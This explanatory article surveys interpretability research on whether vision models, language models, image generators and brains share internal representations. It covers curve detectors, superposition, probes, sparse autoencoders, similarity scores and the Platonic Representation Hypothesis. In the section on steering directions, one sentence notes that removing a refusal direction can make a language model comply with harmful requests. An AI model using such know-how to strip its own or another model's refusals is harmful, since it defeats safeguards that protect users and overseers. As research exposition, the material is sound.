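# Do language models, image generators and brains share representations that interpretability findings can cross?

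## What it means for a finding to carry over

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network. The work is slow, and researchers mostly do it one network at a time. They might find a unit that responds to curves in one image classifier, or a setting that controls refusals in one chatbot. How far such a finding applies to other networks, let alone to brains, depends on what these systems have in common internally. Researchers mean several different things by "in common", and good evidence for one can be poor evidence for another.

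A neural network consists of layers of simple units. InceptionV1, for example, is an image classifier that Google built in 2014 to sort photographs into a thousand categories. A photograph enters as a grid of pixel values. Each unit in the first layer multiplies a small patch of these values by a set of weights, adds up the products, and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. It repeats this at every position in the image. The second layer does the same with the first layer's outputs, and so on up to the last layer, which gives a score for each category. Training sets the weights, so the designers don't choose what each unit responds to.

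A unit's activation is its output. A layer's activations for one input form a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per unit. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) defines a representation as the function that assigns such a point to every input. In practice, the representation researchers study is the cloud of points that a layer assigns to a finite set of inputs. The geometry of the representation is the pattern of distances between those points. The tenth unit of one network has no particular relation to the tenth unit of another, so comparing the two networks' points number by number makes no sense, as Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) explains.

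### Curve detectors

A feature is a property of the input that a network encodes. Some of the best-studied examples are the curve detectors of InceptionV1. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) examines ten units in a layer called 3b. Each unit fires for curves at one orientation and fires less as the curve turns away from it, and together the ten cover most orientations. Color, brightness and texture have little effect on how strongly the units fire.

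Cammarata and colleagues most closely examined unit 3b:379, which fires in only 11% of cases, but a simple drawing of the right curve can push its activation 24 standard deviations above average. When they generated images to excite a curve unit as strongly as possible, they got curves every time. Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand, and the groups separated cleanly by activation. But barely visible changes to a drawn curve can shift the response by several standard deviations, and clear or imperfect curves account for only about 55% of the unit's expected output. Cammarata and colleagues attribute the rest to labeling errors and noise.

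The weights show how the units detect curves. The layer before 3b contains cruder curve detectors, each connected to the later ones by a five-by-five grid of weights. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, found that the positive weights between detectors of similar orientation lie along the shape of the curve. The later unit therefore adds up short pieces of curve in the right places, and pieces of the opposite orientation reduce its activation. A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them.

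### Features as directions

Many features have no unit of their own. One unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Another layer has a unit that responds specifically to cars, but the next layer spreads the car information over units that mostly respond to dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition, meaning that a layer holds more features than it has units.

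Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced the effect in a small network trained to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them. When all the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two opposite pairs. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. The features then interfere with each other a little, but this adds little error if they rarely occur together. The number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so larger spaces can hold far more features. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), common and important features tend to get directions with less interference, while rare ones share directions. A feature could therefore have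 its own unit in one network and be spread over fifty in another.

This motivates the idea that features are directions in activation space, with single units as a special case. A layer's activations are then a sum a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …, where each d is the direction of one feature and each a is how strongly that feature is present. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) credits Elhage and colleagues with popularizing this claim, and notes that "feature" is itself hard to define. Elhage and colleagues prefer to define a feature as a property to which any sufficiently large network will reliably dedicate a unit, though they admit this is slightly circular. The definition also assumes part of what a comparison of networks is supposed to find out, because it excludes anything that appears in only one network.

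Researchers dispute whether all features are directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) judges the strong version of this claim almost certainly false for language models, though directions approximate some features well. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) argue that the curve detectors in InceptionV1 all read from one continuous curved surface, or manifold, on which orientation varies smoothly. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) responds to this general line of argument by proposing that single-direction features can rebuild such shapes. Its example is a set of twelve features related to months, whose activations alone trace out a curved arrangement. The dispute matters for comparing networks because, if orientation is really a ring, two networks could have the same ring but divide it into different units.

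### What each system yields for the same stimulus

Suppose the stimulus is a photograph of a station clock, whose round rim is the kind of shape a curve detector responds to. A vision encoder such as DINOv2 divides the photograph into square patches and produces a vector for each patch at every layer. *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain* (2026) compares eight vision models with electrical recordings from the scalp, using the output of each of the twelve blocks in DINOv2.

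A text-only language model cannot take the photograph as input, so it gets a caption instead. It splits the caption into word fragments and produces a vector for each fragment at every layer. Researchers usually keep the last vector or average them. Huh and colleagues compared vision and language models this way, using captioned pictures from Wikipedia. The caption will probably mention the clock but not the exact curve of its rim, so the language model never receives some of the information that the vision encoder does.

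A diffusion image generator works in the other direction, starting from random noise and removing it in a series of steps, often a few dozen. At each step the same network receives the current noisy picture, the noise level and usually a text prompt, and estimates the noise in the picture. A fixed rule subtracts part of that estimate, and the slightly cleaner picture goes into the next step. The network therefore produces activations in every layer at every step. To record its response to an existing photograph, researchers add a chosen amount of noise to the photograph and run one step. Under heavy noise only the rough layout survives, while under light noise the clock's numerals are still visible.

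Researchers can measure much less of the activity in a brain than in a model. An fMRI scanner tracks blood oxygen in cubes of tissue two or three millimeters wide. Each cube holds hundreds of thousands of neurons or more, and its signal peaks about five seconds after the person sees a clock. An implanted electrode records the spikes of one neuron or a few, to the millisecond, but only where a surgeon placed it. Both kinds of recording also vary when the same person sees the same clock twice, so researchers repeat the stimulus and average the recordings.

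### Probes, steering directions and sparse autoencoders

Three tools recur in this work. In the formulas x stands for the activations of one layer.

A probe is a simple classifier or regression that predicts one property from a network's activations. It computes ŷ = w·x + b, where x is the activation vector, ŷ is the prediction, and researchers fit w and b on labeled examples. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) fits probes that predict dates and the coordinates of places in the United States from layer-16 activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information in an easily readable form, but not that the network uses it.

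A steering direction is a vector v that researchers add to the activations x while the network runs, giving x′ = x + αv, where α sets the strength. Adding a refusal direction to a language model can make it decline harmless requests, and removing that direction can make it comply with harmful ones. A probe's w can differ from the steering vector v for the same feature. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the direction that stores a feature and the direction that reads it can be almost perpendicular, unless both vectors have lengths close to one.

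A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network meant to undo superposition. It approximates activations x as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary: z = TopK(W(x − b)), then x̂ = Dz + b. TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, each column of D is the direction of one feature, and training makes x̂ as close to x as possible. The ten curve units in 3b leave gaps at some orientations. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied SAEs to the early layers and found more curve features that fill such gaps, partly from units that had looked uninterpretable.

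SAEs assume that each feature is a single direction. Fel and colleagues tested this on artificial data made by adding up known circles, spheres and other shapes. A standard SAE recovered about 53% of the variance of each shape, while a variant whose dictionary entries are small groups of directions recovered 93 to 97%.

### Four claims that often run together

Let A be a network that someone has studied and B another network, or a brain.

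| Claim | What researchers test | What they may then conclude about B |
|---|---|---|
| A and B have the same geometry | Whether inputs that lie close together in A also lie close together in B | Which inputs B treats as alike |
| A and B have the same features | Whether a feature of A has a counterpart in B that responds to the same inputs, including artificial ones | What B encodes, so that a label such as "curve opening upward" holds for both |
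| A tool made for A works on B through a fitted map | Whether the probe, steering direction or dictionary still does its job after translation | That the tool is usable on B for that job |
| A and B compute in the same way | Whether matching features connect through matching weights, and whether the same intervention has the same effect | Why B gives its answer, and what will happen if someone changes a part of it |

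Two networks can have the same geometry without having matching units. Rotating a layer's space preserves every distance but mixes the activations of all the units, and if the next layer's weights undo the rotation, the network can behave exactly as before. Two classifiers could therefore arrange curves in the same ring by orientation without a single matching curve unit. Networks can also have the same features but different distances, for example if one gives curves large activations and colors small ones, and the other does the opposite. Similarity scores vary in which of these differences they ignore, and *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) found that a combination of scores sorted models by architecture and training better than any one score.

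Correlation is a weak test of whether two networks share a feature. Olah and colleagues give the example of a fur-texture detector in one network and a dog-body detector in another, which are different features even though their responses to ordinary photographs would usually match. Artificial stimuli help to tell such features apart. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) took SAE features from a vision transformer, an architecture quite unlike InceptionV1, and measured their response to curves at every angle. The transformer's second layer contained curve detectors that each prefer one angle and together span the full range. This is decent evidence for a shared feature, but it doesn't show how the transformer builds it.

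How much a fitted map shows depends on how flexible it is. A map as complicated as InceptionV1 itself could carry the curve detectors over to raw pixels, which would show nothing about pixels, so researchers mostly use linear maps. The map's direction matters too. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, prove that two representations hold the same information about a task only if a map works both ways. A layer's input always maps onto its output, because the layer is that map, but the output usually can't be mapped back because the layer has discarded information. They also show that two representations can be interchangeable for one task while differing in everything the task does not need, so a color probe may not carry over even if a curve probe does.

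The claim about computation is the hardest to establish. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six procedures for checking whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. Four were based on sorting and two on counting. They made 100 networks for each procedure. All 600 reached at least 96% accuracy, so accuracy alone could not distinguish the procedures.

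Real language models differ in this way too. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", models in both the GPT-2 and Pythia families answer "Mary", but earlier studies had found that the two families use different circuits to do so. Sun and Toneva altered parts of each model outside its circuit, then tested whether similarity scores could distinguish the altered copies from the other model. Their measure is near 1 when the scores can't distinguish them. It averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. So someone could study the 160-million-parameter Pythia model and apply the explanation to the 2.8-billion-parameter one, at least for this task.

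For curve detection, the equivalent evidence would be matching weights, which is a high standard. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested their account of InceptionV1 by setting the weights of a small network by hand so that it detected curves. Nobody can do this for a human brain, because its weights are inaccessible. Most of the evidence on brains concerns geometry and fitted maps, and *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) calls the extent of the match between networks and brains controversial.

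### The universality claim and the first direct test

The modern debate took shape in 2020, when Olah and colleagues made three deliberately speculative claims. The third was universality: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." This claim covers both features and computation. They showed curve detectors in four classifiers of different design (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50), along with detectors for boundaries between fine and coarse texture. They had also seen a couple of such low-level features in networks trained on pictures of places instead of objects. They called this evidence anecdotal, and it covered only features, since nobody had compared the circuits across the models. There was also a hint from biology, though it rested on a single neuron in a macaque's visual cortex. That neuron responded strongly to a circular shape with short lines sticking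 out of it, and many artificial curve detectors also respond, oddly, to such lines.

Olah and colleagues wrote that if universality held in the strongest sense, researchers could draw up a kind of periodic table of visual features. If it mostly failed, researchers would have to pick a few important models and hope these stopped changing every year.

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) tested directly whether separately trained networks learn matching units, in the easiest possible case. They trained four networks with the same AlexNet-like architecture on the same photographs. Only the random starting weights differed, and all four networks reached between 58.6% and 58.9% accuracy. For each unit in one network, they found the unit in the same layer of another whose activations correlated with it best. In the first layer, 17% of units had no partner with a correlation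 above 0.5. The share was 37%, 63% and 92% in the next three layers, and 75% in the fifth.

By that count, even near-identical networks share few individual units beyond the early layers. But Li and colleagues also predicted each unit from a weighted sum of units in the other network, with a penalty for using many of them. Good predictions needed an average of 4.7 units in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. They concluded that small groups of units in the two networks cover the same subspace but divide it up differently. For example, one network might use six units for faces and the other five, leaving one of the six without a partner. In the third to fifth layers, the predictions were poor even without the penalty, and Li and colleagues could not tell whether the networks really differed there or the fitting had gone wrong.

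## Measuring the similarity of two representations

The early layers of Li and colleagues' networks seemed to cover much the same space but divide it among units differently. To detect this kind of agreement, a score must ignore some differences between representations but not others. A score is invariant to a change, such as a rotation of the space, if making that change to one representation does not alter the score.

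Researchers disagree about which invariances a score should have. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) points out that there is no independent standard for a good score, so researchers can only test scores on cases where they think they know the answer. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) tested scores on networks that differed only in their random starting weights. A good score should match the third layer of one network with the third layer of another, but several popular scores did not do this reliably.

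Most comparisons between models and brains use one of five scores. For all five, researchers show the same n inputs to both systems and record the activations in two tables, X and Y, with one row per input and one column per unit. The tables can have different numbers of columns. Researchers usually center the tables by subtracting each column's average.

Suppose that two models each have a single unit, and that their activations for six photographs are as follows.

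| | Clock 1 | Clock 2 | Clock 3 | Dog 1 | Dog 2 | Dog 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 11 | 13 |
| Model B | 0 | 3 | 1 | 10 | 13 | 11 |

Both models keep the clocks well apart from the dogs. But the second and third clocks have swapped places, and so have the second and third dogs.

### Comparing all the distances

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, proposed it because nobody knows which unit of a model corresponds to which neuron or which cube of an fMRI scan. Finding such a correspondence usually takes a separate experiment, according to *Representational geometry*. RSA avoids the problem by first comparing inputs within each system. For every pair of inputs i and j, researchers compute the distance between rows i and j of X, which gives a table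 of distances D(X). They do the same for Y, and then correlate the two tables, counting each pair once:

RSA = corr(D(X), D(Y))

Six photographs make 15 pairs, and each pair has a distance in each model. For example, clocks 1 and 2 are 1 apart in model A and 3 apart in model B, while dogs 1 and 3 are 3 apart in A and 1 apart in B. Spearman's correlation is the usual way to compare the two sets of distances. It ranks the distances in each model from smallest to largest and correlates the ranks. In this example it is 0.73.

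Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, recommend comparing distances by rank because an fMRI signal may distort the underlying distances, and ranks stay the same under any distortion that preserves the order of the distances. But a model that predicts many equal distances, such as one that only distinguishes animals from non-animals, can score too high on Spearman's rank correlation. In simulated brain data, two such models scored higher than the model that had generated the data. With Kendall's τ_A, a rank correlation that gives no credit for ties, the true model scored highest.

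Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) uses inner products instead of distances. The inner product of two rows is large when the two inputs activate the same units strongly. After centering, researchers compute the inner product of every pair of rows in each system, which gives two n-by-n tables, K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. CKA is the cosine of the angle between these tables, treated as two long lists of numbers. Kornblith and colleagues show that this equals

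CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The numerator adds up the squared covariances between every unit of one system and every unit of the other. The score runs from 0 to 1. With one unit per model, it is just the squared correlation between the two rows of the example, which is 0.90.

RSA and CKA are closely related. The squared distance between inputs i and j is Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ, where Kᵢⱼ is their inner product, so the inner products determine the distances. Centering the table of squared distances gives back the centered inner products. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) use this link in *Centered Kernel Distance* to apply results about one method to a version of the other. In practice the scores differ, mainly because RSA usually ranks the distances, while CKA gives large values more weight.

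The Procrustes distance asks how closely one cloud of points can be laid over the other by rotating or reflecting it:

d = min over Q of ‖X − YQ‖

Here Q can be any rotation or reflection. If one system has fewer units, researchers can add columns of zeros. The best Q can be calculated exactly, without a search. In the example, the only choices are to leave model B's line alone or to flip it around its center. Leaving it alone is better. Four photographs are then off by 2 each, so the distance is √16 = 4. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) turn this distance into a similarity in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* by dividing it by the size of the centered Y and subtracting the result from 1, which gives 0.68 here.

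Unlike RSA and CKA, the Procrustes method also produces a map that researchers can apply to new inputs. In *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, Saha, He and Khosla (2026) rotated many models' representations into one shared space and scored each image by how similarly the models represented it. Similarity was high for typical, unambiguous pictures and low for cluttered or odd ones, a difference that a single score for the whole set would hide.

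### Comparing only the neighbors

Mutual nearest-neighbor overlap ignores most of the distances. For each input i, researchers list its k nearest neighbors in each system, N_X(i) and N_Y(i), and count how many appear on both lists:

overlap = average over i of |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

At k = 2, each clock's neighbors are the other two clocks in both models, and the same holds for the dogs, so the overlap is 1. At k = 1, the overlap is 0 because every photograph has a different nearest neighbor in the two models. Clock 1, for example, is closest to clock 2 in model A but to clock 3 in model B. Both models therefore group the photographs into the same two classes but differ in which photographs are closest within each class. The CKA of 0.90 alone does not show this difference.

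Two unrelated systems can share neighbors by chance. Their expected overlap is k/(n − 1), because an input's k neighbors in one system are effectively a random draw from the n − 1 other inputs with respect to its neighbors in the other. In the example, chance is 0.4 at k = 2 and 0.2 at k = 1. At k = 5, every photograph has all the others as neighbors, so the overlap is always 1. With 1,024 inputs and k = 10, chance is just under 1%, so even an overlap of 10% would be about ten times chance.

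The number of inputs also affects what the overlap measures. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding inputs while keeping k fixed brings each input's neighbors closer to it, so the score tests finer distinctions. The same pair of models could have an overlap of 0.2 on a thousand images and 0.1 on ten thousand.

CKA's chance level depends on the width of the network as well as the number of inputs. Gröger and colleagues show that for unrelated random representations with d units each and n inputs, it is roughly d/n when d is much smaller than n. With 100 units and 1,000 inputs, two networks with nothing in common would score about 0.1, and wider ones would score more. Researchers can estimate the chance level of any score by shuffling how the inputs are matched between the two representations, a procedure called calibration.

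### Why distances determine neighbors

If all distances between inputs are the same in two models, all neighbors must be the same too. Shi and colleagues set this out in steps. The distances determine the order of all pairs from closest to farthest. That order determines the ranking of the other inputs by their distance from each input, and this ranking determines each input's k nearest neighbors. Each step discards information, so none can be reversed. An RSA score of exactly 1 with Spearman's correlation therefore guarantees an overlap of 1 at every k, provided that no distances are tied.

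Two models can also have perfect nearest-neighbor overlap but low CKA. Suppose six inputs form three close pairs, which model A puts at 0, 1, 10, 11, 100 and 101, and model B at 0, 1, 100, 101, 10 and 11. Each input's nearest neighbor is the other member of its pair in both models, so the overlap at k = 1 is 1. But which pairs are close to each other differs between the models, and CKA is only 0.11. Similarly, two networks could both place clocks near other clocks, while one places clocks closer to wheels and the other places them closer to calendars.

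The guarantee holds only for exact agreement. In the six photographs, CKA was 0.90 even though the overlap at k = 1 was 0, because the large gap between clocks and dogs accounts for nearly all of the CKA score. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) concludes that a rise in one score doesn't show that every aspect of the geometry is converging.

### What a rotation hides

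A layer might have two units, one that responds only to curves, with activation u, and one that responds only to the color red, with activation v. Rotating the space by 45 degrees changes the activations to (u − v)/√2 and (u + v)/√2. The activations for an input with a curve and no red change from (1, 0) to (0.71, 0.71), and those for an input with red and no curve change from (0, 1) to (−0.71, 0.71).

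The rotation leaves the distance between these two inputs at √2 and preserves the distance between every other pair. RSA with Euclidean distances, CKA and neighbor overlap are therefore all exactly 1, and the Procrustes distance is 0, the best possible scores. But the second unit, which responded only to red in the first network, responds equally to red and to curves in the second. A researcher who labeled it "red detector" in the first network would be wrong to use that label in the second.

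Li and colleagues' method of matching single units would detect the change. If curves and red vary independently and by the same amount, each old unit has a correlation of 0.71 with its best match among the new units, compared with 1 for two identical networks.

A rotation doesn't change what a linear probe can decode. If you rotate the weights of a curve probe from the first network by the same 45 degrees, it makes the same predictions in the second. Similarly, Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023) write in *Statistical inference on representational geometries* that if the noise in brain recordings is equally strong in all directions, the distances capture what any linear readout could extract. So these scores are good evidence about the information that two systems make easily available, but no evidence about single units.

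RSA ignores rotation only if the distance it uses does, as *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) states. Many brain studies use the correlation distance, which is 1 minus the correlation between two activity patterns across units. Computing it involves subtracting each pattern's average across units, and a rotation can change that average. Two studies that both report "RSA" may therefore have tested slightly different things.

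### Prediction has a direction

Linear predictivity asks how well a weighted sum of one system's activations predicts the other's. To predict Y from X, researchers choose a table of weights W that makes XW as close to Y as possible, and report the share of variance it explains:

R² = 1 − ‖Y − XW‖² / ‖Y‖²

When there are more units than inputs, W can usually fit even noise perfectly, so the score means little unless researchers test W on inputs they did not use to fit it.

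Brain-Score, a benchmark described by Kubilius, Schrimpf and colleagues (2019) in *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs*, ranks vision models by how well they match the monkey visual system. Monkeys looked at 2,560 images of objects pasted onto random backgrounds, each for a tenth of a second, while electrodes recorded from 88 sites in visual area V4 and 168 in the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a later area important for recognizing objects. Kubilius and colleagues reduced each model's activations to 1,000 dimensions and used 90% of the images to fit a regression predicting each site's responses from those activations. They then correlated the predictions with the actual responses to the other 10%, repeated this ten times with different splits, and took the median over sites as the model's score.

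Unlike the scores so far, this one can change when X and Y are swapped. Suppose system A encodes two independent features, u and v, with equal variance, while system B encodes only u. A predicts B perfectly, because the regression can put all its weight on u. B predicts u but not v, which accounts for half of A's variance, so R² is 1 in one direction and 0.5 in the other. If v had three times the variance of u, the second figure would drop to 0.25. With equal variances, CKA is 0.71 in both directions, which shows that the two systems differ but not which one encodes more.

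A model that predicts a brain area well may also encode a great deal that the area does not. The usual score wouldn't detect this excess. Predicting the model from the brain would help reveal it, although a poor result could mean only that the electrodes missed the relevant neurons. A different test, called model stitching, maps activations from one network to another, feeds them into the rest of the second network, and checks whether that network still performs its task.

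In the comparison of the five scores below, a rotation includes reflections and any reordering of the units. An invertible linear map can also stretch some directions more than others, as long as it doesn't shrink any to zero.

| Score | Ignores rotation | Ignores rescaling of all activations | Ignores any invertible linear map | Six photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA (Euclidean distance, Spearman) | Yes | Yes | No | 0.73 |
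| Linear CKA | Yes | Yes | No | 0.90 |
| Procrustes distance | Yes | Only if both tables are first scaled to the same size | No | 4, where 0 is perfect |
| Neighbor overlap (Euclidean distance) | Yes | Yes | No | 1 at k = 2, 0 at k = 1 |
| Linear predictivity (R²) | Yes | Yes | Only in the predicting system | 0.90, fitted to all six |

Brain-Score's version differs a little from the last row. It scores each recording site separately, so mixing the sites together could change the median.

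### How much should a score ignore?

Some researchers have argued that a similarity measure should ignore any invertible linear map applied to either representation, because the next layer's weights could undo it, just as they could undo a rotation. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) has this property. It finds the weighted sum of X's units and the weighted sum of Y's units that correlate most strongly, then the most correlated pair that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The similarity score is the average of these correlations or of their squares.

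Kornblith and colleagues raise two objections to similarity scores that ignore all invertible linear maps. One is a theorem that such a score gives the same result for any two representations with at least as many units as inputs, as long as no input's activations are a weighted sum of the others'. With that many units, a linear map can turn one representation into the other, so the score can't distinguish them. This happens in practice, because some image classifiers have layers with more units than their training data has images.

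The other objection is that the size of a direction carries information. In simple cases, networks learn the directions with the most variance first, and networks with different starting weights end up with similar large directions. Suppose system A encodes feature u with variance 100 and feature v with variance 1, and system B encodes u with variance 100 and an unrelated feature w with variance 1. The average squared correlation in CCA is 0.5 because one of the two directions matches. CKA is 0.9999. If the systems shared only the small direction, CCA would still give 0.5, but CKA would fall to 0.0001.

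For interpretability, CKA can overstate how similar two representations are, because the feature of interest often accounts for little of the variance. If v in that example were a rare but important feature, such as whether a request is dangerous, two language models could differ on it entirely and still have a CKA of almost 1. A high-variance direction may also reflect something trivial that both systems pick up from the input, such as overall brightness.

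I think the argument that the next layer could undo a linear map is weaker than it looks, because the next layer may not do so. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) gives the example of batch normalization, a standard step that shifts and rescales each unit. It is essentially an invertible linear map, yet it changes how a network behaves.

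### Noise ceilings

Even a perfect model of the brain can score well below 1, because the recordings vary each time the same stimulus is shown. The noise ceiling is the expected score of a perfect model on the same noisy data.

In the simplest case, each recording is a fixed response to the stimulus plus random noise. If two recordings of the same neuron correlate at r across stimuli, a perfect model correlates with one recording at √r, which is the noise ceiling. For r = 0.64, the ceiling is 0.8. A model that scores 0.6 reaches 75% of that ceiling, but it explains 0.36 of the variance out of a possible 0.64, or 56%. Papers report both kinds of percentage, and the difference is large enough to mislead readers who confuse them.

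For RSA, Nili and colleagues estimate the ceiling from the differences between people. They average everyone's table of distances and correlate this average with each person's own table. The result overestimates the ceiling, because the average includes each person's own noise, so it serves as an upper bound. They then repeat the calculation, but compare each person's table with the average of everyone else's. This underestimates the ceiling, because an average over a limited number of people is noisy, so it serves as a lower bound. If the best model falls short of this range, researchers need a better model. If it reaches the range but the range is far below 1, they need better data before they can find the model's remaining faults.

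Repeating the stimulus isn't always possible, because a person who hears a story a second time already knows the ending and processes it differently. *Shared functional specialization in transformer-based language models and the human brain* (2024) therefore uses the average response of all the listeners in place of the perfect model. This average includes the listener being tested, so the ceiling is somewhat too high, which makes the model's share of it somewhat too low.

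Another option is to drop unreliable neurons. In one of their extra datasets, recorded with electrodes near the end of their life, Kubilius and colleagues kept only the 86 of 288 neurons whose responses were consistent enough. The score then applies only to those neurons.

Noise also inflates the measured distances. Two recordings of the response to the same clock will be some distance apart, though the true distance is zero. Averaging over repeats shrinks this error. Researchers can also estimate the difference between two stimuli twice, from separate recordings, and combine the estimates so that the noise cancels on average. Distances computed this way are sometimes negative, which allows them to average zero when the true distance is zero.

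An electrode array samples a few hundred neurons out of millions, and no experiment can show every possible image. Xiong and colleagues prove that no formula can estimate CKA or the squared Procrustes distance from such samples without bias. They propose a related distance that can be estimated without bias, computed from the same centered tables as CKA but without dividing by their size. With M images and N neurons or units from each system, their bound on the estimate's error depends on 1/M + 2/N. The bound doesn't get worse for complex stimuli such as natural photographs. Once an experiment has far more images than neurons, adding images barely improves the bound.

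## The argument that capable models converge

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis to explain the resemblance between networks that similarity scores only measure. They argue that capable networks are converging on one representation, a statistical model of the world that produces the data. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of objects, and the training data correspond to those shadows.

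The argument has three premises:

1. Images and text are observations of the same world.
2. Training on either kind of data recovers which observations tend to occur together.
3. Fewer representations remain possible as networks train on more tasks, become larger and favor simple solutions.

If these premises hold, a network trained on images and a network trained on text should end up with much the same geometry. Huh and colleagues prove this for an idealized version of the first two premises, but their argument for the third is informal.

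### From co-occurrence to distances

In the idealized world, events happen one after another, and each kind of data records every event in its own way. Within each kind of data, an event always produces the same record and different events never share one, so the mapping from events to records is one-to-one.

The network f is an ideal contrastive learner trained on pairs of observations. In positive pairs, the two observations occurred close together in time, while in negative pairs they are independent random draws. The network turns each observation into a vector, and training adjusts f until the inner product ⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ equals the log odds that the pair (a, b) is positive.

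Let P(a, b) be the probability that a positive pair consists of a and b, let P(a) be how often a occurs overall, and let q be the share of training pairs that are positive. Bayes' rule gives the odds as q·P(a, b) / ((1 − q)·P(a)·P(b)). Taking logarithms,

⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)·P(b))] + log [q / (1 − q)]

The first term on the right is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of a and b. It is positive if they occur together more often than chance and negative if less often. The other term is a constant that cancels out of the formula that turns inner products into squared distances, so PMI alone determines the geometry.

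Suppose the world has only three colors, all equally common, and 24 positive pairs of neighboring pixels divide up as follows.

| | Red | Orange | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Orange | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Blue | 1 | 1 | 6 |

By chance, each cell would hold 24/9, or about 2.67, pairs. The PMI of red and orange is log(3/2.67) = 0.12, and that of red and blue is log(1/2.67) = −0.98. If 8 out of 11 training pairs are positive, the constant is 0.98, which makes each inner product the logarithm of the number in the table. Red and blue get log 1 = 0, so their vectors are perpendicular. The distance from red to orange is √(log 4 + log 4 − 2 log 3) = 0.76, and the distance from red to blue is √(log 4 + log 6) = 1.78.

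This calculation doesn't depend on "red" being a pixel value. If a second network learns from words, and each event has exactly one word, the words occur together exactly as often as the colors do. The table and the distances are then the same, so the two networks' vectors can differ only by a rotation or reflection.

Not every table of PMI values can be a table of inner products, because no vector has a negative inner product with itself. Huh and colleagues prove that vectors with the required inner products exist if the world is smooth enough, which roughly means that each event recurs near itself often enough.

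### Captions leave things out

The most obvious objection is to the one-to-one mapping. Suppose the language in the example has a single word for red and orange. If we add up the counts for the two colors and recompute the PMI, the text network puts both at one point, 1.74 from blue, while the image network keeps them 0.76 apart. More training doesn't remove this difference, because the text doesn't distinguish the two colors.

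Huh and colleagues accept that images and text can each carry information the other lacks. Their examples are the experience of watching a total solar eclipse, which text can't fully convey, and the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", which no picture obviously expresses. They suggest a weaker hypothesis, in which agreement rises only up to a cap set by the information the two inputs share and by each network's capacity. They leave open whether the cap matters in practice. One reason to think it might not is CLIP, a pair of encoders trained to match images with their captions. This training rewards only what images and text have in common, yet CLIP does well on many purely visual tasks. Huh and colleagues also found that longer captions raise the measured agreement, as expected if shared information limits it.

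Alexei Efros, a computer vision researcher at Berkeley who has advised three of the four authors, thinks they are wrong. He told Quanta Magazine that the Wikipedia pictures and captions in their test contained very similar information by design, while most of what people encounter is hard to translate between images and text. For example, he said that reading an art museum's catalog is no substitute for visiting the museum.

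Real data are also many-to-many. A photograph of a dog on a beach has many correct captions, and each fits many other photographs. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) points out that nearest-neighbor overlap counts this as disagreement between the networks, even though it comes from the data. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) proposes a correction that uses several observations of the same scene to estimate how much of the shortfall in the score comes from noise. Missing information therefore weakens the theoretical argument for convergence, but it also makes low scores harder to interpret as evidence against convergence.

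### Real networks are not ideal learners

Language models learn to predict the next word fragment, not to classify pairs. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) shows that this training objective doesn't determine the geometry of their representations. In a perfect language model, the inner product of the vector for the preceding text and the output vector for a fragment equals the log probability of that fragment, plus a term that depends only on the text. Applying any invertible linear map to all the text vectors, and the matching inverse to the output vectors, leaves every prediction unchanged. Two perfect language models could therefore have quite different distances between the same sentences. If real models have similar distances, something other than the accuracy of their predictions must explain it.

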